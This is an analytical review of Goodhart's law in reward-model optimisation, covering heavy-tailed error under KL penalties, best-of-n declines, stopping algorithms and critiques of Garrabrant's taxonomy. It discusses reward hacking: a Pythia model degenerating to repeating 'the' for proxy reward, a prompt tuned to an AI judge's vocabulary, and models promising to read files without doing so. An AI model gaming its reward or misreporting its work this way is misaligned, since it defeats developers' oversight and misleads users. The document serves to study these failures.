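Selecting above a threshold is more like best-of-n than like reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Developers who use the penalty hope that a policy close to the base policy will keep producing outputs that the proxy scores accurately.

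Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed error can defeat this. If proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. Their construction leaves the base policy almost unchanged and raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t. That adds about c or more to the average score, at a cost of at most about

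(c/t) · log( 1 / P(score > t) )

Suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, and a policy raises that probability to c/t, with c = 10. With t = 10,000, the policy produces an extreme output once in 1,000 tries, for a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 tries, for 0.0003 nats. The average score rises by about 10 or more in both cases. As t grows, the divergence approaches zero. It would approach 10 nats if the tail were exponential, and would grow without limit if the tail were normal.

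This result applies to language models because a model generates its answer one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some policy can produce any reweighting of the base policy's answers. Kwa and colleagues also proved that a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy can barely change the average of a light-tailed quantity. So if the true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have enormous proxy scores and almost no KL divergence, but barely more true reward than the base policy. A developer monitoring only the KL divergence would not detect the problem. These results do not assume that the error and the true reward are independent.

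When both are light-tailed and independent, the news is better. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the true reward has no ceiling, it grows without limit under the optimal policy as the penalty shrinks to zero. (Their formal statement omits independence, but their discussion says the result needs it.) There is a simple way to see why. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(score/λ), which splits into

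exp(x/λ) · exp(z/λ)

With independent error, the second factor, exp(z/λ), has the same average at every level of true reward. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised it directly with the same λ. The error adds to the KL divergence without lowering the true reward. For heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(z/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the argument fails.

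Training may not find bad policies even when they exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would probably increase the KL divergence and the reward together, which might leave room for real improvement. They worry more about training that caps the KL divergence or adjusts the penalty to hold it at a target. Once a policy sometimes produces outputs with huge errors, it can raise its average score most easily by making those errors larger. To stay within the cap, it must then produce those outputs less often or give worse answers the rest of the time, and giving worse answers lowers the average score far less.

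Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training Pythia 1B, a small open language model. They used a reward model as the true reward and created the proxy by adding an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward, which many developers do, would have prevented this.

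Clipping isn't always harmless. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Another option is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw that bounds the gap between proxy and true reward when a policy's chi-squared divergence is limited. This measure averages the ratio of new to old probabilities rather than its logarithm, so it rises much more when a policy makes rare outputs common. In the example with c = 10, it rises from about a million to about 100 million as the KL divergence falls from 0.02 to 0.0003. The drawback, according to the comment, is that such a limit also stops a policy from becoming much better than its base policy at tasks where the base policy rarely succeeds.

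### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short answers from the chat model Llama 2 7B with Starling alone. The smaller model's scores for random strings looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama answers. Starling's scores for random strings were heavier-tailed than normal, but it was unclear from the plots whether the tail was heavy in the technical sense. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the results for the Llama answers, since nobody would use a source of random tokens as a base policy.

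Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token strings, using a gradient-guided method that other researchers had developed for breaking chatbots' safeguards. The best string scored only about 2.2, and Llama's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340 nats. A policy that behaved like Llama 99% of the time and produced this string the other 1% would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain at most about 0.026 points of reward. A developer could gain far more with the same KL divergence by selecting the top one in about 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. Making rare, high-scoring outputs more likely is worthwhile only if the score rises fast enough to offset their improbability, and here it did not come close.

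These results suggest that the error is light-tailed but don't establish it. Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of the proxy score, because measuring the error would require the true reward. The proxy score is the sum of the true reward and the error, and a light-tailed sum usually has light-tailed parts. The exception is when extreme values cancel, which Kwa and colleagues consider unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a speculative account of how this could happen. If an output is disastrous but the proxy gives it an ordinary score, the error is enormous. The proxy score could then have unremarkable tails while the error's upper tail mirrored the true reward's lower tail, and sampling more proxy scores wouldn't reveal this.

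The samples also reached less far than Gao and colleagues' best-of-n runs, which used up to 60,000 draws, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Both reward models are small and old by current standards. A model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs and therefore a maximum score, so its scores cannot strictly have heavy tails. A heavy-tailed distribution is therefore useful only if it describes the scores well over the range that optimisation can reach.

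If the tails are light, independent error cannot explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, which is the best-known example of proxy failure. Kwa and colleagues, three of the people most associated with explaining such failure by tails, think the most likely cause is instead that error and true reward are not independent, and that optimising for error activates features people dislike. They leave open the possibility that better searches would find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

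### What independent error cannot do

A result in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* helps distinguish these explanations. If error is independent of the true reward, selecting outputs whose proxy score is above a threshold t never lowers the expected true reward below its starting level, whatever the tails look like. Among outputs with error z, those that pass have a true reward of at least t − z, and their average can't be lower than the average of all outputs. This holds for every z, so it also holds for the selected outputs as a whole.

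The same is true of any rule that favours higher scores. Let w(s) be the weight that the rule gives to score s, where w never decreases as s rises. Draw two outputs independently, with true rewards x and x′, and give both the same error z. Whichever has the higher true reward has at least as much weight, so

(x − x′) · ( w(x + z) − w(x′ + z) ) ≥ 0

Taking the average of the left-hand side over x and x′ gives twice the covariance between true reward and weight at that z, so this covariance is never negative. Because the error is independent, the average true reward is the same at every z. Averaging over z then gives

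E[X · w(X + Z)] ≥ E[X] · E[w(X + Z)]

Dividing both sides by the average weight leaves the expected true reward after selection on the left and the starting level on the right.

Best-of-n never gives an output less weight for scoring higher on the proxy, since it weights each output in proportion to uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the output's percentile on the proxy. The same is true of quantilisation and of the ideal solution to training with a KL penalty, which weights outputs by exp(score/λ). It may not be true of actual reinforcement learning, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score. If best-of-n pushes the average true reward below the base policy's, the error and the true reward must be dependent. A fall from the peak that stops above the starting level doesn't show dependence, since heavy-tailed independent noise could also cause it.

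Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the test concerns whether the error is independent of the true reward among those answers, not across a whole dataset. The test also applies if a reward model stretches or compresses the true reward before adding noise, even though the proxy minus the true reward would then depend on the true reward. The proof still works if we replace x + z with h(x) + z for any function h that never decreases. A fall in the true reward below its starting value therefore rules out independent noise around any such rescaling of the true reward.

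Some readers were too reassured by the theorem, or worried that others would be. One commenter objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it was no worse than not optimising, and imagined an AI company concluding that it could do no harm. Thomas and Kwa replied that the lower limit on the outcome comes from their assumption of independence, which they had made to study the regressional effect.

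### When error depends on the goal

Even a slight dependence between the error and the true reward can push the outcome below that lower limit. Suppose half of a model's answers are careful, with a true reward of 1, and the evaluator scores them perfectly. The other half are bluster, with a true reward of 0, and the evaluator gives them either 10 or −10 with equal probability. The evaluator is right on average about both kinds, and its errors are bounded. But every answer that scores above 1 is bluster, so selecting strongly for high scores lowers the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.

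*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* contains a more general construction, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved an extreme version. In their example, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets thicker as the goal gets worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls towards minus infinity. Strong selection favours the outputs with the most extreme errors, so the result depends on how good those outputs are.

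Dependence can also remove the safety that light tails seemed to offer. Kwa and colleagues start with a standard normal true reward and independent normal error with a variance of 4, for which the expected true reward grows steadily with the threshold. They then delete the error from every output whose true reward lies outside the range −1 to 1. The evaluator is now more accurate, still unbiased and still light-tailed, but the expected true reward no longer grows without limit. The best outputs have lost the lucky errors that used to carry them over the threshold, while mediocre ones have kept theirs. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because normal error strongly favours the top of the range.)

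Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to do without the assumption of independence. They distinguish four outcomes by what happens as the proxy rises:

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | approaches zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not specified | stays below some level short of its maximum |
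| Strong | not specified | approaches its minimum |

"Strong" has a harsher meaning here than in the 2024 paper, where the goal could fall back to its average and go no lower.

Majka and El-Mhamdi worked through one light-tailed case and one heavy-tailed case. If the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign whatever the correlation between them, which affects only how fast the goal improves. This result relies on the normal distribution, as the example with the deleted errors shows, although Majka and El-Mhamdi describe it as a result about light tails in general.

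In the heavy-tailed case, the goal has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. If the error's density falls as z⁻ᵇ and its smallest value is η, then for a high threshold m the expected goal is approximately

(η/m)ᵇ⁻¹

The expected goal approaches zero, the worst possible value, and it does so faster when b is larger, that is, when the error's tail is lighter. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the expected goal is about one ten-thousandth for b = 3 and one hundred-millionth for b = 5. This runs against the usual advice to prefer light-tailed error, but the example doesn't isolate the effect of the tail, because changing b also changes how closely error and goal are linked. With a lighter tail, an error of a given size occurs only where the goal is even lower, and this link between error and goal causes the expected goal to fall toward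 zero.

### Whether real error resembles independent noise

A reviewer of the 2023 post praised the mathematics but thought the model was too simple for most applications, chiefly because a real proxy's error is unlikely to be independent of the goal. The reviewer argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in ordinary circumstances may be unrelated or even opposed to the goal in others. For example, a smile usually indicates a happy person, but it would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one full of superhumanly clever manipulation. In Garrabrant's terms, the first failure is extremal and the second is probably adversarial, and neither looks like random noise.

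Thomas and Kwa had anticipated part of this. In their post, they called independence a really strong assumption and gave a reason it might fail. More complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate, so true reward and error would both vary more among them. In the comments, they said they consider the extremal effect more important overall but had wanted to show that things can go badly even without it. When they extended the work to KL penalties in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), they dropped the independence assumption and called it the weakest part of the earlier post.

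The theorem about heavy-tailed error and KL penalties doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, so a commenter on the 2024 post went too far in arguing that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". If a developer finds that a proxy's error is heavy-tailed and has no reason to think the true reward is too, a small KL divergence is no evidence of safety. But light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is also independent, or nearly so. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appear to be light-tailed, so the objection about independence applies to them in full. To forecast what happens to such a proxy, a developer would need to know how good the outputs with the largest errors are, which can't be inferred from the shape of the tail.

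## The case that decline depends on where errors lie and what the optimiser can reach

Some researchers look at which outputs the proxy overrates and how easily an optimiser can reach them, rather than at the distribution of errors. On this view, the true reward falls once the optimiser runs out of good outputs to favour and starts favouring overrated ones. This can happen even if the overrated outputs are ordinary and the errors are small.

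### A decline with only three answers

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) imagines a model that can give only three answers to a prompt. The proxy is 0.6 times the answer's true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the preference data rewarded.

| Answer | Chance per draw | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
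| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flawed | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy performs well on ordinary outputs. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, and when two draws differ in quality, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time.

Gans used the example to show that reinforcement learning with an ever weaker KL penalty ends at the flawed answer. Best-of-n produces a decline too, and the whole curve is easy to calculate. It returns the flawed answer if any of the n draws is flawed, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It returns the fair answer only if every draw is fair, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the good answer, so the expected quality is

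0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 · 0.49ⁿ

The last term, the quality lost by returning fair answers, almost vanishes within a few draws, while the middle term shrinks by 2% with every draw. Expected quality starts at 0.743, peaks at 0.844 with 4 draws, and falls to 0.748 with 18. With 19 draws it drops below its starting level, to 0.741, and with 100 it is 0.466.

This decline happens because the proxy gives its highest score to the worst answer, and 19 draws include that answer about a third of the time. It doesn't require random noise, since each answer always gets the same score, or a new kind of output, since the base policy already gives all three answers. Nobody is trying to exploit the proxy, and the errors all lie between −0.28 and 0.24, so heavy tails aren't the cause.

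If the flawed answer were a hundred times rarer, with the other two still equally common, quality would peak at 0.899 with 11 draws and stay above its starting level until about 1,800 draws. The proxy's error would be the same, but best-of-n would need many more draws to reach it.

### How often the true reward can turn

The same reasoning works for any number of outputs. Let g(u) be the average true reward of outputs at percentile u of the proxy score. Best-of-n selects percentiles with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true reward is

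R(n) = ∫ g(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

If we treat n as continuous and g as smooth, integrating by parts gives the slope of this curve:

R′(n) = ∫ g′(u) · uⁿ · log(1/u) du

The slope is thus a weighted sum of the slopes of g. The weight is greatest at u = e^(−1/n), which is about the 37th percentile for n = 1, the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. Whether further draws help or hurt depends mainly on whether the true reward rises or falls with the proxy score around that percentile.

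Khalaf and colleagues state a general theorem about curves like this. It covers any method with a single setting, such as n, where raising the setting always makes higher-scoring outputs more likely relative to lower-scoring ones. Best-of-n satisfies this condition, and so does the ideal solution to training with a KL penalty. They conclude that if the true reward is also bounded, its expected value either moves in one direction as the setting increases or has exactly one turning point.

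As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose that

g(u) = 0.9045u − 1.764u² + u³

The expected true reward under best-of-n then rises from 0.114 to 0.121 at n = 2, falls to 0.119 at n = 5, and rises again towards 0.141. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to one that changes with the setting. For best-of-n, weight shifts to higher proxy percentiles as n grows, and the slope formula shows that the expected true reward, R, can't change direction more often than g, the true reward at each percentile. R therefore has at most one turning point if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

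Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four regimes by whether the true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the range:

| Regime | Lowest-scoring outputs | Highest-scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises | rises |
| Gains, then decline ("reward hacking") | rises | falls |
| Decline, then recovery ("reward grokking") | falls | rises |
| Immediate decline | falls | falls |

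The right-hand column determines how the curve ends, because the weight concentrates on the highest scores as n grows. The other column is a less reliable guide to how the curve begins, because at n = 1 the weight covers the whole range and the very lowest scores count for little. Going from one draw to two helps exactly when the true reward correlates positively with the proxy percentile. A proxy that tracked the true reward up to the 10th percentile and opposed it above that would belong in the second row, but would do harm from the second draw. The table doesn't classify the three-answer example, because g is flat at both ends, but g rises once and falls once, so the curve turns only once.

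Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found the same four shapes for problems with right and wrong answers. More draws help at first if a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. What happens in the end depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, accuracy rises and then falls when right answers have the higher mean, μ₁ > μ₀, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ₀ > σ₁. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

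n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₀)² / 2(σ₀ − σ₁)² )

Gains followed by decline can therefore occur even when scores are light-tailed. If right answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 draws. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.2 moves it to about 270,000, so a forecast needs very good estimates of these standard deviations. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, a combination that leads to eventual decline.

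### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the best place to stop. The developer scores a sample of outputs with both the proxy and the true reward, or a trusted substitute such as a more expensive reward model. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves

∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

for n, which is another way of writing R′(n) = 0. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses at random among the n draws with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · score). There it looks for the λ at which the true reward and the proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the outputs selected.

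In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the top 5%. From about 50 draws onwards, the softer method with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Tuning λ also avoided the decline with small reward models they trained on comparisons, some of which included 25% label noise.

HedgeTune needs true rewards for the outputs that determine the turning point, though, and those outputs become rarer as n grows. Locating a turning point near n = 1,000 depends on outputs around the top 0.1%, so if a developer labelled outputs at random, only about one label in a thousand would be useful. If g turns more than once, the equation can have several solutions, some of which are low points rather than peaks.

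Yano and colleagues try to do without true rewards by fitting two normal distributions to the proxy scores as they arrive. They treat the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers and stop at the estimated crossover. With a reward model that was especially prone to decline, this beat ordinary best-of-n on problems where more draws eventually lowered accuracy, but gained nothing where accuracy kept rising. The method assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which is part of what a developer would want to check.

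### Running out of room

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it, for agents that move between a finite number of states. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

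A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can fall while the proxy rises. Suppose the proxy increases straight up the page, and the true reward increases in a direction 60° to the right of that. Each unit of upward movement raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. The policy then meets a boundary that it cannot cross, which slopes up to the left at 45°. Moving up along this boundary still raises the proxy, but each unit of movement changes the true reward by sin(45° − 60°), or about −0.26. If the true reward's direction were only 30° from the proxy's, the same movement would raise the true reward by about 0.26.

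Along a ceiling with slope φ, the proxy improves at sin φ times its unobstructed rate, and the developer can measure this ratio. The true reward changes at a rate of sin(φ − θ), which is negative when φ is less than θ, so the developer should stop optimising when the ratio drops below sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved a version of this rule for any number of dimensions. They also showed that the proxy improves more slowly on each successive face that a steepest-ascent path meets, which is why the risk of decline grows with optimisation pressure.

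The experiments used small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated transitions, and yielded 30,400 data points. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most of them would have kept rising. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, and if that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

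The three-answer example fits this account. Best-of-n first replaces fair answers with good ones. Once no fair answers remain, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing good answers with flawed ones. The angle between the proxy and true quality would be a poor guide here because it counts all three answers equally. It is exactly 90°, as if the two were unrelated. Their correlation is 0.88 only because the base policy rarely gives the flawed answer.

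### Why distance is a poor measure of danger

When errors are bounded, the KL divergence from the base policy limits the damage optimisation can do. If errors span a range of M, optimisation can change the average error by at most M · √(KL/2) (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). KL divergence would be a reasonable measure of risk if optimisation did harm mainly by leading the policy to outputs that the base policy rarely produces.

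Wahi mainly argues that such a limit can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are. In one counterexample, the base policy gives three outputs with equal probability, and the proxy overrates only the second, by 1. One method can move the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 nats. Another can move them to 0.333, 0.4 and 0.267, a divergence of only 0.013 nats. The first method can move much further from the base policy, but doing so makes the overrated output less likely, so its largest possible average error is the initial 0.333, compared with 0.4 for the second method.

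Wahi also compares two proxies in a model with five outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The base policy's true reward is 0.31. Under proxy A, best-of-n raises it to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, about 1.1 nats from the base policy, and larger n lowers it towards 0.1. Under proxy B, best-of-n lowers it to 0.18 at n = 2, less than 0.2 nats from the base policy. A developer who kept the divergence below 0.2 nats would miss most of the gains from proxy A and still suffer much of the harm from proxy B.

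Restricting the optimiser has similarly mixed results. As a rough stand-in for editing a prompt, Wahi considered a method that can only shift all five probabilities together along one feature. Pushed to its limit, this method ends with a true reward of 0.60 under proxy A, because it can't concentrate on the rarest output, but 0.04 under proxy B. Small edits can also exploit a real evaluator. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

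Which outputs are easy to reach also depends on the training method. Policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjusts a policy in proportion to how often it already produces each output. In a simplified model where outputs share no features, an output's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) grows at the rate

probability × (proxy score − current average score)

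At the start of the three-answer example, this value is 0.033 for the good answer and 0.0018 for the flawed one. Training would therefore favour the good answer first, and quality would climb to nearly 0.9 and stay there for a long time, even though the flawed answer has the highest score. Best-of-n with the same proxy and base policy starts to do harm at 19 draws.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect this kind of training over a fixed period. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. In a real network, outputs share features, so training that makes some long answers more likely may make longer ones more likely too. Optimisation could then move in small steps until it reaches a flaw such as overrating length, however rare the longest answers were at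 first.

The practical evidence is also less encouraging than the theorem. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models and tried to predict which reward models would give the best results. Giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs did not consistently improve their predictions. Ignoring ranking errors when the worse outputs scored below the policy's average usually helped, but the correlation with the results stayed below 0.4.

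### Which of the four names fits

Garrabrant's sampling rule excludes causal failure in the three-answer example under best-of-n, and there is no second agent to make the failure adversarial.

This case could reasonably be called regressional, since the spurious feature moves the proxy without moving quality. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, uses the term broadly enough to cover it, describing regressional Goodhart as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. But for purely regressional error, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest score, which here is the worst answer.

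Defenders of the taxonomy would more likely call the example extremal, with good reason. Answers improve as the score rises to 0.62 and get worse above it, which looks like what Manheim and Garrabrant call a change of regime. The extremal effect concerns rare cases with high scores, so defenders can argue that asking where the errors lie only adds detail to a mechanism Garrabrant had already named.

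This reply depends on taking "extreme" to mean "highest-scoring" rather than "unfamiliar". The flawed answer appears once in 50 draws and scores only 0.02 more than the good one. If that counts as extreme, so does output a under Wahi's proxy B, which has the highest score but makes up half of the base policy's output. The label then couldn't help anyone forecast a decline, because it would cover every decline under best-of-n, including those caused by heavy-tailed independent noise, which are regressional by definition. Selecting more strongly for high scores can lower the true reward only if some higher-scoring outputs are worse than the ones they replace.

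Another problem with the broad meaning of "extremal" is that quantilisation, which Garrabrant recommended against extremal failure, works for only some of the cases it covers. In the three-answer example, choosing at random from the top-scoring half of outputs gives an expected quality of 0.88, better than best-of-n achieves with any number of draws. Under proxy B, the top half consists entirely of output a, so quantilisation gives a true reward of zero. If "extremal" covers only unfamiliar outputs, staying close to the base policy is sensible advice again, but the taxonomy then has no obvious name for the failure under proxy B.

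## The case that the effects overlap too much to predict, tested on long answers

Sceptics think the four categories overlap too much for anyone to apply them consistently, so they would expect disputes like the one over the three-answer example. If each observer can choose the label afterwards, nobody can check a forecast of extremal failure.

### Objections to the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls "adversarial" too broad and also argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law, because the law is about measures that stop working once people target them. Suppose taller basketball players are better on average, across the whole range of heights. A club that recruits by height will miss the best player, but height was already an imperfect guide, and recruiting by it doesn't make it a worse one. The post proposes reserving the name "Goodhart" for losses beyond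 those that the imperfect correlation already implied.

If every inexact measure suffers regressional loss, a developer learns very little from knowing that a proxy will suffer it. But this argument depends on the goal continuing to rise with the proxy. Thomas and Kwa showed that independent heavy-tailed noise can eliminate the gains entirely, and at that point the measure has surely stopped working. A sceptic could reply that this makes the category even less useful, since "regressional" then covers both a harmless shortfall and a total loss.

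The post also objects that the definitions use different vocabularies. Garrabrant defines regressional and extremal failure statistically, causal failure by how someone raises the proxy, and adversarial failure by whose interests are involved. This makes it hard to show that the categories are exclusive or complete. The post's author later accepted the mix of vocabularies as probably the best anyone can do. Still, one failure can have several correct labels, because each label describes a different aspect of it.

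One forum user tried to apply the taxonomy to an everyday proxy, how much other people agree with you. Powerful people hear more agreement, and the user could not decide which effect that was. The user called it adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue for extremal.

A commenter suggested distinguishing two of the effects by when the proxy fails. Regressional proxies fail as soon as someone optimises them, while extremal ones work until they reach very high values. The commenter's example of regressional failure was a hypothetical filter that empties an inbox by deleting all incoming email. By Garrabrant's definitions that is a causal failure, because the filter changes the proxy without getting any work done.

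A few confused forum users are weak evidence against a taxonomy. *Some Comments* proposes sorting a large collection of known examples into the four categories, which would be a better test. If several people did this independently, their rate of agreement would show how serious the problem is.

### A theorem that fits all four labels

Researchers have similar trouble. *The Compliance Gap*, by Kwan Soo Shin, includes a theorem about training that rewards only what a model writes, when the user also cares about what it does. For example, an auditor may want the model to open every file individually, but the reward depends only on the final report. The theorem states that, provided behaviour varies, for any policy with the highest possible reward there is another that has the same reward and serves the user better. Shin classifies this as regressional Goodhart.

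Others might not call this failure regressional, because the score's main flaw is a missing variable rather than noise. Gao and colleagues treat a proxy's failure to depend on relevant features as extremal. A model that learns to write "I read every file" without reading them raises its score without advancing the goal, which sounds causal. Shin also compares the user to an employer who can't observe an employee's actions, which suggests an adversarial reading.

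These labels lead to different predictions. If skipping files doesn't affect the reward, training shouldn't particularly push models to skip them. If skipping files saves effort that the model can spend on raising its score, training should make the problem worse. Shin concludes that models will on average promise more than they do, but the theorem supports only the claim that the reward doesn't depend on this behaviour. In Shin's experiments, none of six models read the files individually in any of 60 sessions under default conditions. Removing the tools that let models process files in bulk raised compliance from 0% to 75%, so in this case a list of the available shortcuts was more informative than any of the four labels.

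### Two rival classifications

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar proposed classifying failures by the stage of development at which they arise. Designers start with an ideal, choose a formalism for expressing it, write a reward in that formalism, and implement the reward in code. Krakovna and Kumar match regressional failure to choosing a formalism that can't quite express the ideal, and extremal failure to writing the wrong reward in that formalism. They match causal failure to flaws in the code that let an agent tamper with its reward. In adversarial failure, the exploited gap can arise at any stage.

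Krakovna and Kumar's scheme predicts which repairs will work. Writing a better reward function won't stop an agent that has found a way to overwrite its reward, and more secure code won't help if a model pads its answers because the reward favours length. The four effects alone don't identify which part of the system to repair. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure, however, that the choice of formalism separates regressional from extremal failure.

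*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead classifies failures by what someone got wrong about cause and effect. A *structural* error is a mistake about which variables affect which, a *functional* error is about the shape of a relationship, and a *randomness* error is about the distribution of the noise. Each can happen because the person learned the wrong thing at the start, because the world then changed, or because their own intervention changed it.

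This scheme predicts some failures that the four effects leave out. For example, a reward model could fail because users start asking different kinds of questions, even if nobody optimises harder or tries to game it. The scheme also helps decide what data to collect. If a reward model has learned a straight line where the true relationship bends, comparisons from beyond the bend will correct it. If it treats a correlation as causal, more data of the same kind may only increase its confidence in that error.

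The two schemes map differently onto Garrabrant's. Both consider actions that raise the measured score directly rather than through the goal. Krakovna and Kumar call this causal Goodhart, whereas Mateusz calls it regressional if the action also affects the goal. Neither post includes a forecast that anyone could check against data.

### What the two readings of length predict

Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, and Gao and colleagues use this tendency to illustrate two of the four effects. In their extremal example, longer answers are better up to a point, but the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher past that point. In their causal example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) treats the exploitation of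 length, bullet points and confident tone as purely causal.

Length is a fair test of whether the labels mean anything because the two readings predict different results. To illustrate the causal reading, suppose an answer's length is the number of useful words plus the number of rambling words, which vary independently with standard deviations of 60 and 30. Useful words then account for 3,600/(3,600 + 900), or 80%, of the variance in length. If we select an answer that is naturally 100 words longer than average, it will contain, on average, 80 more useful words. If we instead train a model and it learns to add 100 words of padding, its answers will contain no more useful words than before.

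On the extremal reading, length itself affects quality, perhaps as

quality = ℓ − ℓ²/800

where ℓ is the length in words. Quality peaks at 400 words, and a 600-word answer is no better than a 200-word one. It doesn't matter how an answer came to be 600 words long, so picking and training both fail past the same point.

Comparing naturally long answers with padded ones of the same length would help tell the readings apart. If the natural answers are better at every length and keep improving as they get longer, the failure is causal. If both kinds decline beyond the same length, it is extremal. If both effects are present, padded answers would be worse at every length and natural ones would eventually decline too.

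### Whether training counts as intervention

The causal prediction assumes that training changes answers in a way that picking doesn't. In theory, training with a KL penalty need not. The ideal policy only reweights the base policy's answers according to their scores, so two answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities:

π(y | score = s) = π₀(y | score = s)

At any given score, the trained policy's answers are therefore exactly as good on average as the base policy's. A developer could get the same result, very slowly, by sampling from the base policy and keeping high-scoring answers more often. Ideal training of this kind is selection under Garrabrant's sampling rule, so it can't produce causal failure.

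Gao and colleagues raise a related idea when they try to explain why larger policies did not overoptimise more. They cite work that treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. On that view, the reward only reweights the answers the initial policy could already give.

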